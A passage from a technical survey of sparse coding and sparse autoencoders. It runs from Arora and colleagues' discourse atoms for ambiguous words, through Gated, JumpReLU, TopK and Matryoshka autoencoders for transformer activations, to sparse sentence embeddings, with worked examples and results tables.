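A vector can be split into a sum in infinitely many ways, so knowing that it is a sum is not enough to identify the vectors that were added. The vector for "bank" in the example, (1.48, 0.66), also equals 0.8 × (1.6, 0.5) + 0.2 × (1.0, 1.3).

Other words narrow down the choice of directions. A discourse about clothing should produce "trousers" and "blouse" as well as "tie", so a single direction should help to describe all three. Arora and colleagues therefore looked for a dictionary of about 2,000 atoms, shared by some 60,000 words, such that every word vector is approximately a sum of at most five atoms. On average, each atom is used for up to 150 words. The word vectors came from 3 billion words of Wikipedia. They had 300 coordinates, fewer than the number of atoms, so the dictionary is overcomplete.

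This is sparse coding with a fixed limit on L0 instead of an L1 penalty. The limit does not shrink the nonzero weights, but it makes the search much harder, since there are about 265 trillion ways to choose five atoms from 2,000. The paper uses a standard approximate method, k-SVD, which starts with randomly chosen word vectors as atoms and alternates between two steps.

1. With the atoms fixed, find a code for each word. The usual shortcut is to choose the atom that best matches the word, subtract its contribution, choose the best match for what is left, and stop after five.
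2. Update the atoms one at a time. For each atom, take the words that use it and subtract the contributions of their other atoms. Singular value decomposition then finds the single direction that best fits these remainders. That direction becomes the new atom, and each word's position along it becomes its new weight.

The weights were almost always positive, although the method does not require this. Arora and colleagues suggest this is because the discourses a word occurs in explain its use better than the ones it doesn't occur in.

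These are the five atoms for "tie" and for "spring", each shown by its three nearest words.

| Atoms for "tie" | Atoms for "spring" |
|---|---|
| trousers, blouse, waistcoat | beginning, until, months |
| season, teams, winning | dampers, brakes, suspension |
| scoreline, goalless, equaliser | flower, flowers, flowering |
| wires, cables, wiring | creek, brook, river |
| operatic, soprano, mezzo | humid, winters, summers |

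The atoms for "tie" include the garment and the drawn match, and those for "spring" include the car part and the stream. The paper counts the last atom in each column as a mistake and reports that the method often gets the last one or two wrong. The last atom for "tie", about opera singers, has no obvious connection with the word, though the last one for "spring", about hot and cold weather, has some. The atoms also do not correspond one to one with senses, since two of those for "tie" are about sport. The results for "bank" are worse. Its atoms include banking and rivers, but also one about mosques and bazaars and another about the occult. The cap of five probably causes some of these errors, because a word with two or three main senses can still use up to five atoms, and the extra ones fit whatever remains of the word's vector.

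The search for atoms starts at random, so the atoms it finds could depend on the starting point. In five runs, about two-thirds of the atoms in one run had a near-duplicate in the others, while the remaining third depended on the starting point. This agreement is much higher than the 7% overlap that Xia and Zhu reported for SPINE, although the two studies measured different things. Arora and colleagues merged the runs and dropped the unstable atoms, which left 2,376. They then removed about 10% as meaningless, such as an atom for the surnames of people called Albert, leaving 2,095.

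An atom is closer to a topic than to a dictionary sense. Khodak, Risteski and colleagues (2017), in *Extending and Improving Wordnet via Unsupervised Word Embeddings*, point out that WordNet has far more senses than there are atoms, and that going beyond a few thousand atoms only produces repeats. They instead treat a sense as a word paired with an atom, and describe it by a group of words close to both. This can separate Fox News from the film company 20th Century Fox. They used the method to help build WordNets for French and Russian, which beat the best earlier automatic versions on a combined score for precision and recall.

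### The police lineup test

To measure how well atoms match senses, Arora and colleagues built a test from 200 ambiguous words with 704 senses, each described by eight related words. One sense of "axe", for example, was described by "handle, harvest, cutting, split, tool, wood, battle, chop". As in a police lineup, the program has to pick out a word's senses from a list of 20 that also includes senses of other words. Ten graduate students took the same test, with 20 words each.

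| Test-taker | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers (5) | 85% | 79% |
| Non-native speakers (5) | 74% | 54% |
| Atoms, choosing two senses | 76% | 50% |
| Atoms, choosing four senses | 63% | 70% |

Precision is the share of chosen senses that are right, and recall is the share of right senses that are chosen. Picking four senses at random would give about 18% precision and 20% recall. The program does about as well as the non-native speakers, whose individual precision ranged from 51% to 94%.

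The test doesn't isolate what the atoms contribute, because the program scores each sense by its similarity to an atom plus its similarity to the word's own vector. The wrong senses come from other words picked at random, so the vector for "axe" alone could already reject most of them. Comparing the program with one that uses only the word vector would show how much the atoms add.

The results also depend on the starting vectors. They were almost the same with GloVe and 2 to 5 points lower with word2vec. With the NNSE vectors of Murphy and colleagues, precision and recall both fell by 23 points.

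A harder test is word sense induction, in which a program sorts sentences containing a word into groups by sense. On the SemEval 2010 benchmark for this task, the atoms did about as well as earlier methods that cluster each word's contexts directly. Small differences between methods don't mean much here, because one of the benchmark's two scores tends to rise and the other to fall as a method makes more groups. The atoms have a practical advantage over clustering because they come from the word vectors alone, without the original text, and all words share them.

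### Word factors

If a word vector is a sum of its contexts, it should contain more than senses. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning*, found a wider range of components, which they call word factors. They learned 1,000 factors from 300-coordinate GloVe vectors, using non-negative weights. They replaced the limit of five with an L1 penalty because words may need different numbers of factors. They tried to name each factor by reading the words with the largest weights on it, but could not find a meaning for just under 10% of the factors.

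"Apple" splits into factors for technology, fruit, dessert and organism. "China" has a factor for countries, one for Chinese place names and, because the training text ignored capital letters, one for pottery. Other factors represent grammatical or general properties, and a word can have several of these within a single sense. "Won" combines factors for matches, awards and sports with one for the past tense, and there are also factors for superlatives and for female words.

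The factors also help to diagnose word vectors. "King" has a bedding factor in vectors trained on a crawl of the web, where king-size beds are often mentioned, but not in vectors trained on Wikipedia. In fastText, which builds word vectors from fragments of words, "sing" has a large weight on the present-tense factor, apparently because it ends in "ing".

Adding a factor to a word vector can change its meaning in the expected way. "King" plus four times the female factor is closest to "queen", and "hospital" plus four times the vehicle factor is closest to "ambulance". These are selected examples, and Zhang and colleagues give no success rate.

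The usual method for solving analogies answers "bad is to worse as cheap is to what?" by finding the word nearest to worse − bad + cheap, which gives "cheapest" instead of "cheaper". Zhang and colleagues added a filter that requires the answer to have a larger weight on the relevant group of factors than the words on the other side of the relation. For "man is to woman as king is to what?", the answer must have a larger weight on the female factors than "man" and "king" do.

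| Vectors | Usual method | With factor filter |
|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | 72.7% | 76.6% |
| CBOW | 72.6% | 75.6% |
| GloVe | 72.7% | 78.0% |
| fastText | 74.4% | 75.9% |

Templeton found that sparse codes do badly on analogies when they replace the dense vectors. This method avoids that problem by searching with the dense vectors and using the factors only to rule out wrong answers. The comparison with the usual method favors the factors, because the filter uses information about which relation each group of questions tests and the usual method does not. The result shows that the factors reliably separate properties such as gender and tense, but not that they help a program solve analogies without that information.

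### Choosing a sense in context

A sum of senses does not show which one a particular sentence uses, so Chang, Chi and colleagues (2018), in *xSense*, combined sparse codes with context to choose. Their system takes a word's five largest latents from a sparse autoencoder, whose decoder columns they treat as discourse atoms, and weights these latents by how well they match the rest of the sentence. A second network then writes a dictionary-style definition.

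For "band" in a sentence about vocalists, xSense selects a latent whose top words are "punk, tracklist, hiphop" and generates the definition "A group of musicians actors or dancers who perform together". Three annotators ranked definitions from four systems for 200 examples. They ranked xSense first 34% of the time, against 31% for a system that does not use the sentence. The gap was wider for words that appeared with at least three senses, 43% against 28%, but this comparison is based on about 60 judgements.

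The definitions are weak evidence about the latents, because the network that writes them also receives the original word vector and the sentence. In one example, about tying knots, the definition was correct, but the chosen latent's top words were "unbeaten, tiebreaker, victor". In another, about fishing for bass, the chosen latent concerned boats and the sea, but the definition described a bass guitar.

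### Grammar, stop words and context

The random-walk model treats a text as a series of topics. Words such as "the" and "of" occur whatever the topic, so a discourse vector explains very little about them. Arora and colleagues therefore leave such words out when they compare atoms with sentences. They also report that the method works better for nouns than for other parts of speech.

The random-walk model leaves out grammar because the words in a window do not depend on one another once the discourse is fixed. *Understanding Composition of Word Embeddings via Tensor Decomposition* (Frandsen and Ge, 2019) extends the model to pairs such as an adjective and its noun. In the original model, the natural vector for a phrase is the sum of its word vectors, v_a + v_b. The extended model adds a correction T(v_a, v_b, ·), where T is a three-way table of numbers learned from how often three words occur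 together. The correction depends on both words, so the vector for "complex number" can differ from the sum of the vectors for "complex" and "number". A code that describes each word separately cannot include this correction. The past-tense and superlative factors of Zhang and colleagues show that word vectors contain grammatical information, which the random-walk model does not predict.

The theorems also apply only to methods that give each word one vector. A transformer's activations for "bank" depend on the sentence, so they need not mix the river and money senses. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) tested this in GPT-2 small in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*. They took pairs of sentences that use a word such as "space" in the same sense or in different senses, and checked whether the most active latent for the word changed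 when the sense did. It changed more often in deeper layers, and more often for the output of attention than for the MLP or the residual stream. This fits the idea that the network separates senses gradually, using information from the surrounding words.

Even large models do not fully separate a word's senses. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared MLP activations for 407 ambiguous words in nine transformers with up to 70 billion parameters. Activations were more similar for the same word used with two different meanings than for two different words with the same meaning. In Llama 2 70B, the largest of the nine, the average cosine similarities were 0.117 and 0.076, respectively. In sparse autoencoders for two small models, 18% to 36% of the latents active on these words responded about equally to both senses.

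Such latents are not necessarily failures of sparse coding, because the model may represent a word's identity as well as its meaning. If it does, an accurate dictionary should include both. In a transformer, the vector for "bank" may still be a sum of shared directions, but some of them identify the word itself, and which sense directions are included depends on the sentence.

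## Sparse autoencoders and the rules that select active latents

NNSE, SPOWV and k-SVD search for the code of each word separately. This is practical for 60,000 words with one vector each, but a transformer computes a new activation for every token at every layer. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), for example, trained a dictionary on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) avoids the search by training an encoder, a second set of weights that predicts the code in one pass.

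### Searching for a code or predicting it

A standard search method is the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA). For non-negative codes, it starts with every weight at zero and repeats the update

a ← max(0, a + 2ηDᵀ(x − Da) − ηλ),

where η is the step size. The product Dᵀ(x − Da) measures how well each atom matches the part of x that is still missing. Atoms that match it gain weight, and every weight then loses the same small amount.

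This example uses the earlier dictionary of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6), the vector (1.6, 1.2), a penalty of λ = 0.4 and a step size of 0.25. The first update gives the weights 0.7, 0.5 and 0.9, and the second gives 0.69, 0.48 and 0.92. The diagonal atom's weight keeps growing by about 0.02 per step while the other two weights shrink. It takes 46 steps for both of those to reach zero, and the diagonal weight then settles at 1.8. FISTA, the "fast" version of the algorithm, needs fewer steps because it carries momentum from one update to the next.

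Matching pursuit is the greedy search described earlier for discourse atoms. Here it picks the diagonal atom first, because that atom's dot product with the vector is 2.0, compared with 1.6 and 1.2 for the others. Subtracting that atom's contribution leaves nothing, so the search stops. Orthogonal matching pursuit also refits the weights of all the chosen atoms after each new choice.

An encoder instead computes a = σ(Wx + c), where each row of W belongs to one latent, c is a list of biases, and σ is a simple rule that sets some values to zero. The entries of Wx + c are called pre-activations. If the rows of W equal the atoms and the biases are zero, the pre-activations in the example are 1.6, 1.2 and 2.0. The encoder has to select atoms from these values alone, because it can't subtract one atom's contribution and recompute them.

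*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that orthogonal matching pursuit was about 11,000 times slower than the encoder for an ordinary autoencoder.

### The amortisation gap

The encoder amortises the search for codes, which means it spreads the computation over all the inputs it will process. This leaves an amortisation gap, the difference between the best code an encoder can predict and the best code a search could find. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that the gap can't be zero for a one-layer encoder, even where a search could recover every code.

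Suppose that N features share M dimensions, with N greater than M, and that an input may contain two or more of them. The proof, here for positive weights, has four steps:

1. Give the encoder each feature on its own and write the pre-activations in a table with N rows and N columns. If σ sets negative values to zero, the diagonal entries must equal the true weights and the rest must be zero or negative.
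2. Give it two features together. The encoder is linear before σ, so the first feature's pre-activation is its own value plus whatever the second feature contributes. The total must still equal the first feature's true weight, so the second must contribute exactly zero.
3. The same holds for every pair, so every entry off the diagonal is zero and the table has N independent rows.
4. Each row is a linear function of a vector with only M coordinates, so the table can have at most M independent rows. This is a contradiction.

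The theorem concerns exact recovery of every possible code, so an encoder could still be nearly right on almost all inputs in practice. The proof includes no estimate of the size of the gap, and it doesn't apply to encoders with several layers.

To measure the gap, O'Neill and colleagues generated data from 16 features in eight dimensions, with three active at a time, and gave each method the true dictionary. The correlation with the true codes was nearly 10% higher for an MLP encoder than for a one-layer encoder. Starting from the one-layer encoder's code and optimising it for each input worked best.

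They also trained three dictionaries of 16,896 atoms on activations from GPT-2 small:

| Encoder | Normalised error | Active latents (L0) | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer (standard SAE) | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% |
| MLP with one hidden layer | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% |
| Iterative search, 100 steps | 0.070 | 18.6 | 0% |

The MLP encoder has a lower error than the standard SAE and uses fewer active latents. The iterative search has the highest error but uses about half as many active latents, so the table doesn't show whether it is better or worse. Its weights were never exactly zero, so none of its latents can count as dead (never activating). Its count of 18.6 active latents leaves out weights below 0.00001.

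A better search may not help much if the dictionary is wrong. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on artificial data and tested them on held-out combinations of features. FISTA recovered the codes almost perfectly when given the true dictionary, even with 10,000 features. But it did no better than an SAE's own encoder when it used the dictionary that the SAE had learned, because many of the atoms pointed in the wrong directions. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports a similar result for real language models, where searching for better codes with a trained dictionary only very slightly reduced the part of the error that is not a linear function of the activation.

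Sun, Wang and Hu (2026), in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, blame the shared encoder for several faults, including dead latents. They found that these faults became less severe as they relied less on the encoder. Their compromise, LocA-SAE, groups latents with similar directions, which takes less computation than a separate search for every input.

These findings are compatible. During training, the dictionary learns only from the codes the encoder produces, so a poor encoder can leave a poor dictionary, which a later search can't repair. But the encoder can't be the only cause, because Barin-Pacela and colleagues also learned dictionaries using FISTA throughout, and with 5,000 features those atoms had an average cosine of only about 0.25 to the true ones.

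### SPINE

SPINE, the autoencoder for word vectors that Xia and Zhu later tested for stability, controls sparsity through penalties on the whole collection of codes. Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) trained it on the vectors of 15,000 common words, turning each vector's 300 coordinates into 1,000 latents. They added random noise to each input vector so that the codes would not depend on small details. The noise made the codes 6% sparser at a similar reconstruction error.

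The encoder's activation function is a capped ReLU. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative values with zero, and the cap also replaces values above 1 with 1. Every latent therefore lies between 0 and 1. The training loss has three parts, which the chosen settings weight equally:

- The reconstruction loss is the average squared error, ‖x − x̂‖².
- The average-sparsity loss is the sum over latents of max(0, ρⱼ − ρ*)², where ρⱼ is the average value of latent j over all words and ρ* is a target, set to 0.15.
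- The partial-sparsity loss is the sum over latents of aⱼ(1 − aⱼ), averaged over all words.

A latent that is fully active for a few words can have the same average activation as one that is partly active for all of them. Suppose one latent has the value 0.5 for each of four words, and another has the value 1 for two words and 0 for the other two. Both average 0.5, so the average-sparsity loss is the same for both. An L1 penalty is also the same, since both sets of values add up to 2. But the partial-sparsity loss adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 per word for the first latent and nothing for the second, because a(1 − a) is zero when a is 0 or 1.

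Adding the partial-sparsity loss made the GloVe codes 22% sparser and the word2vec codes 67% sparser at comparable reconstruction error.

The average-sparsity loss discourages latents that are active for too many words. If one latent is at 1 for all four words and another is always at 0, the L1 penalty is the same as if each were at 1 for two words. With a target of 0.5, however, the average-sparsity loss is 0.25 in the first case and 0 in the second. Subramanian and colleagues report that replacing their two losses with an L1 penalty gave less coherent latents at the same reconstruction error. In their human tests, SPINE's latents were also much more coherent than SPOWV's.

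The drawback of the partial-sparsity loss is that it pushes codes towards 0 or 1. The penalty is largest for a latent at 0.5, even if the word has the property to a moderate degree.

### The standard autoencoder

Autoencoders for transformer activations usually have no cap and no target average. Gao and colleagues take their baseline from 2023 work by Bricken and colleagues. In the notation used so far, it is

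a = ReLU(W(x − b) + c),

x̂ = Da + b.

The bias b is a learned centre for the activations, subtracted before encoding and added back after decoding. Training adjusts W, c, D and b together by gradient descent to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁.

This is the sparse coding objective, except that the encoder computes the code. As before, the atoms need a fixed length, unless the penalty multiplies each latent by the length of its atom so that lengthening an atom does not lower the penalty.

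The squared error also depends on the scale of the input. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (Xiao and Wilson, 2026) gives the example of two directions scaled by 100 and by 1. If the errors in the two directions are equal before scaling, the error in the larger direction then counts 10,000 times as much, so the autoencoder mostly learns to reconstruct that direction. Gao and colleagues scale every activation to length 1, which gives tokens equal weight but doesn't remove the differences in scale between directions.

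As the three-atom example showed, the L1 penalty makes weights too small. With λ = 0.4, the correct weight of 2 becomes 1.8. This adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the squared error but lowers the penalty by 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The code already had only one active latent, so the smaller weight worsens the reconstruction without making the code sparser.

This effect is known as shrinkage. When atoms don't overlap, every weight loses the same 0.2, so weak features lose the largest share of their weight. A correct weight of 0.3 becomes 0.1, and anything below 0.2 becomes 0. Scaling the weights back up after training doesn't fully correct this, because the encoder and the atoms have also adapted to the penalty. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) found this in their experiments in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*.

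### Gated autoencoders

The encoder has to detect which features are present and also estimate how strong they are. Rajamanoharan and colleagues separated these two jobs so that the penalty would affect only detection. Their Gated SAE computes

a = [W_g(x − b) + c_g > 0] × ReLU(W_m(x − b) + c_m),

where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, separately for each latent. The bracket is the gate, and the ReLU supplies the weight. In the three-atom example, the gate's pre-activation could shrink from 2 to 1.8 without doing any harm, because it is still positive and the other part can still supply the full weight of 2.

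The gate is hard to train because its output jumps from 0 to 1, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The penalty therefore applies to the gate's pre-activations, g, before the jump. The full loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖ReLU(g)‖₁ + ‖x − x̂_g‖²,

where x̂_g is a reconstruction made from ReLU(g) instead of a. The last term forces the gate to respond to features that help with reconstruction. It uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so the shrunken gate values can't distort the dictionary.

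Each row of W_m is the matching row of W_g multiplied by a positive number, which avoids doubling the size of the encoder. This assumes that the best direction for detecting a feature is also the right one for measuring its strength.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared Gated SAEs with standard sparse autoencoders on Pythia-2.8B, Gemma-7B and a one-layer model. Each training step of a Gated SAE takes up to 50% more computation, so they gave the standard autoencoders 50% more latents. They measured how well each language model still predicted text when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced its activations. Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents for similar results on this measure.

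### JumpReLU

With shared rows, a Gated SAE is equivalent to a simpler autoencoder in which each latent has a threshold θ. This activation function, JumpReLU, gives

t if t > θ, and 0 otherwise,

where t is the pre-activation. The three-atom example shows how it differs from a ReLU. The pre-activations are 1.6, 1.2 and 2.0, and only the diagonal atom belongs in the code. A ReLU encoder could remove the other two with a bias of −1.6, but this would also reduce the correct weight from 2.0 to 0.4. JumpReLU with a threshold of 1.7 removes the same two atoms and leaves the correct weight at 2.0.

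The rule works only if a latent's pre-activation is usually higher when its feature is present than when only overlapping features are present. With a threshold of 1.7, the code would also leave out the diagonal atom when its true weight was 1.5.

In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trained JumpReLU autoencoders with a penalty on L0 itself, λ‖a‖₀. The penalty is λ for each active latent regardless of its weight, so it causes no shrinkage. For an atom that overlaps with no others, removing a weight t adds t² to the squared error, so keeping the latent lowers the total loss when t² is greater than λ. With λ = 0.4, weights above about 0.63 keep their full size.

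L0 still has no useful gradient for a single input. Over many inputs, though, a slightly higher threshold switches off a few more latents, so the average loss changes smoothly. Its gradient with respect to a threshold is

(B − λ) × p(θ),

where B is the average rise in squared error from switching off activations at the threshold, and p(θ) is how densely pre-activations occur there. If B is less than λ, these activations aren't worth their cost and gradient descent raises the threshold. The method estimates the gradient from inputs whose pre-activations fall within a narrow window around θ. A window that is too narrow gives noisy estimates, and one that is too wide gives biased estimates.

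Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on three layers of Gemma 2 9B. At the same L0, JumpReLU reconstructed activations better than Gated SAEs and at least as well as TopK, the rule described next. JumpReLU and TopK both had more latents active on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did. In the JumpReLU dictionaries, these latents tended to be hard to interpret, but there were fewer than 80 of them, less than 0.06% of the dictionary. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) later used JumpReLU for a public collection of autoencoders covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models.

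### Fixed and shared budgets

TopK controls L0 directly. It keeps the k largest pre-activations for each input and sets the rest to zero:

a = TopK(W(x − b)).

TopK's loss is only the squared error, so no penalty shrinks the latent activations and there is no penalty weight λ to tune. Gao and colleagues compared several rules using dictionaries of 32,768 latents. TopK reconstructed activations better than ReLU at the same L0 and about as well as Gated SAEs. Its advantage over ReLU grew with dictionary size.

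TopK keeps the same number of latents, k, for every token. BatchTopK, from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), lets this number vary by keeping the n × k largest values across a batch of n inputs. Suppose two inputs have pre-activations (5, 4, 3) and (2, 0.5, 0.1), and k is 2. BatchTopK keeps the four largest values, 5, 4, 3 and 2, so the first input has three active latents and the second has one.

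| Rule | First input | Second input | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | (5, 4, 0) | (2, 0.5, 0) | 9.01 |
| BatchTopK | (5, 4, 3) | (2, 0, 0) | 0.26 |

The errors are calculated on the assumption that the atoms are at right angles and the pre-activations are the correct weights. TopK must discard the 3 from the first input, although it is larger than any value in the second. BatchTopK keeps the 3 and discards the 0.5 instead.

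During training, BatchTopK's code for a token depends on which other tokens are in the batch. To remove this dependence after training, BatchTopK averages the smallest positive activation it keeps in each training batch and uses the result as a single threshold. The autoencoder then works like JumpReLU, but with the same threshold for every latent. The method assumes that activation sizes are comparable across latents and inputs, so an important feature whose activation is always small may be dropped in favor of larger ones.

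On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK at every budget tested. When reconstructions replaced the model's activations, BatchTopK harmed the model's predictions less than JumpReLU did, but only at a budget of 16.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes several newer rules for controlling how many latents are active. AdaptiveK learns to estimate each input's complexity and uses that to set the number of active latents. Top-AFA also varies this number, using an approximation that assumes the atoms are almost at right angles to each other. Group bias adaptation divides the latents into groups and adjusts how often each group is active. It needs a good guess about how common the features are, and with the wrong frequencies its recovery of artificial features fell from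 100% to 3.9%.

In each of the original comparisons, the new method reconstructed activations at least as well as the older ones at a given L0. This is progress on the stated objective, but the objective is only a proxy for finding useful features, and a code could meet it perfectly and still be useless for understanding the model. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary, with an atom for every possible direction, could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent.

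### Changing what the autoencoder has to learn

All the rules above still favor dictionaries that merge features which often occur together, just as sparse coding could merge the single bars in Hoyer's images. Two newer approaches are meant to prevent this merging by changing the reconstruction task or the training data.

A Matryoshka SAE, named after the nested Russian dolls, has to reconstruct each activation several times, using only the first m₁ latents, then the first m₂, and so on up to the full dictionary. Its reconstruction loss is

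Σᵢ ‖x − (D₁:ₘᵢ a₁:ₘᵢ + b)‖²,

where D₁:ₘᵢ contains the first mᵢ atoms and a₁:ₘᵢ their weights. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the sizes are either fixed in advance or drawn at random for each batch.

For example, suppose that fruit has the direction (1, 0) and that the activation for "pear" is (1, 0.5). A dictionary could encode "pear" with a single atom in its exact direction and leave the fruit latent at zero. This is the sparsest code, but it does not show that a pear is a fruit. Suppose instead that the smallest nested dictionary contains only the fruit atom. The squared error at that level is 1.25 if the fruit latent is zero and 0.25 if it is 1. The loss therefore favours keeping the fruit latent active and using a later latent for what distinguishes pears from other fruit.

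The nesting assumes that features come in levels, with broad ones that are useful on their own and narrower ones that refine them. The extra terms also compete with the full reconstruction and can make it less accurate. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting also doesn't guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity levels.

Masked regularisation changes the input text rather than the loss. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, replaced a random 30% of tokens with "..." before running the language model, then trained Matryoshka autoencoders on the resulting activations. The masking breaks up common word combinations, which should make it less useful to merge the words' features.

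The loss in reconstruction quality was small. At an L0 of 20, explained variance fell from 0.722 to 0.713 for Pythia-160M and from 0.535 to 0.531 for Gemma-2-2B. At an L0 of 160, it rose by about 0.01 for both. Masking half the tokens instead lowered the Pythia figure to 0.695. Masking also reduced absorption, in which a narrow latent activates in place of a broad one on some inputs, at every L0 for Pythia. For Gemma, it reduced absorption at an L0 of 20 and 40 but slightly increased it at 80 and 160. The dictionaries had only 4,096 latents, so it is unclear whether the method would work as well with larger ones.

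### Dead latents

Many latents stop activating during training and never recover. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it hasn't been active in 10 million tokens. They found that up to 90% of latents could die without countermeasures. They also cite a 2024 autoencoder from Anthropic with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive.

A dead latent can't easily recover. Its weight is zero for every input, so changing its atom doesn't affect the reconstruction. Small changes to its encoder row also have no effect as long as the pre-activation stays below zero, below the threshold or outside the top k. The gradient therefore doesn't indicate how to make the latent useful. Dead latents waste computation and leave fewer atoms for the reconstruction.

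An early remedy for dead latents was resampling, which periodically gives them new starting values. O'Neill and colleagues reset dead latents to random directions every 15,000 steps, but with the standard encoder, 11% of latents were still dead at the end of training.

Gao and colleagues used two other measures. They started the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent initially responded to its own atom. They also added an auxiliary loss, which other researchers call AuxK:

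‖e − ê‖², where e = x − x̂.

Here e is the reconstruction error left by the active latents, and ê is a reconstruction of e that uses only the dead latents with the highest pre-activations. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used 512 of these in their own TopK autoencoders. Training ê to match e gives dead latents a gradient again and moves them towards whatever the dictionary is missing. With both measures, only 7% of the 16 million latents in the largest autoencoder were dead, which is still more than a million.

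Gated SAEs needed resampling with the original L1 penalty, but not when the penalty multiplied each gate value by the length of its atom.

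## Sparse codes for sentences and documents

A sentence embedding has to combine everything a sentence conveys, including who does what, the tone and the grammatical form, so its sparse code should have very different kinds of latents active at once. These latents are harder to describe than word latents. A researcher can rank every word in a vocabulary by its weight on a latent, but not every possible sentence, so the description depends on which collection of sentences the researcher ranks. The top ten sentences may also share several properties, any of which the latent could represent.

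### Three sparse sentence models

Trifonov, Ganea and colleagues (2018), in *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings*, started from an autoencoder in which one recurrent network encodes a sentence word by word into a single vector and a second reconstructs the sentence from that vector. They trained this model on more than 500,000 sentences of film dialogue and, separately, on more than 600,000 photo captions. They then tried three ways of making the vectors sparse.

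The k-SVD version leaves the trained networks unchanged. It takes their 500-coordinate vectors and looks for a dictionary of 2,000 atoms that minimises

Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − Daᵢ‖², with ‖aᵢ‖₀ ≤ k and every atom of length 1.

Arora and colleagues had used the same method to find word senses, with k set to 5. Trifonov and colleagues tried values from 15 to 100.

The k-Sparse version applies the limit during training by inserting the TopK rule, a = TopK(z), between the two networks. The second network generates the sentence from a alone, and gradients flow back only through the k coordinates that the rule keeps, so both networks learn to work within the limit.

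Sparsemax lets the number of active latents vary from sentence to sentence. It replaces z with the closest list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1:

a = the p that minimises ‖p − z/τ‖², with pⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ pⱼ = 1.

The temperature τ controls the sparsity. For z = (1, 0.8, 0.1), a temperature of 2 gives (0.52, 0.42, 0.07), a temperature of 1 gives (0.6, 0.4, 0) and a temperature of 0.1 gives (1, 0, 0). Because the weights always sum to 1, a large weight can mean that a feature is strong or only that few others are present.

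### What the sentence codes kept and lost

With k = 15, the k-Sparse model usually kept the grammar and topic of a caption but changed the details. It turned "Two cars parked on the sidewalk" into "two buses parked on the curb", and an open box "containing four cucumbers" into one that "makes delicious doughnuts". The k-SVD version made fewer such errors.

Some latents of the k-Sparse model are easy to name. The top ten captions for one of them all describe something lying down, such as a cat on a suitcase or a man on a beach. Another latent mostly picks out parked vehicles, but its list also includes a bowl of food on a table and a boy on a bench. A third has captions about goats, kites and bed sheets near the top of its list, with no obvious theme. Other latents pick out opening phrases, such as "there is a" and "person riding", whether the person is on a skateboard, a horse or an elephant.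 These latents are probably useful because the network must reproduce a sentence word for word, including an opening phrase that adds little to the meaning.

Trifonov and colleagues found that these patterns became clearer as k fell. They judged the k-Sparse latents clearer than the k-SVD ones, although the two had equal automatic coherence scores on captions at k = 15.

They then tested the film-dialogue codes on SentEval, a standard collection of sentence tasks, using logistic regression. The last two rows of the table are correlations with human ratings, and the others are percentages.

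| Task | Dense | k-SVD, k = 15 | k-Sparse, k = 15 | Sparsemax, τ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 59.4 | 55.5 | 58.2 | 54.6 |
| Product reviews, positive or negative | 66.0 | 62.9 | 67.6 | 64.6 |
| Film lines, positive or negative | 60.6 | 57.3 | 62.2 | 55.5 |
| Type of question | 77.6 | 70.2 | 76.8 | 65.8 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 75.5 | 59.7 | 72.5 | 64.3 |
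| Relatedness of two sentences | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Similarity of two sentences (STS14) | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

The k-SVD codes did worse than the dense vectors on all 11 SentEval tasks, with the largest gaps on tasks that compare two sentences. Lost information probably doesn't fully explain this, since k-SVD reconstructed sentences better than k-Sparse did. Templeton's word codes had a similar weakness on analogies.

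Trifonov and colleagues suggest that sparse features may help a simple classifier, because the k-Sparse codes beat the dense vectors on some sentiment tasks. But the codes did so only at k = 15 and scored below the dense vectors on the same tasks at k = 20, 50 and 100, so the gain could be chance. The dense model is also a weak baseline, scoring only 59.4% on film reviews, where guessing would get about 50%.

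### Autoencoders for search embeddings

The k-SVD codes describe vectors that already exist, while k-Sparse and Sparsemax training produces new vectors, so the two need different tests. A code that explains an existing embedding should preserve what the embedding does, including its mistakes, whereas a new representation only has to be readable and good at its task.

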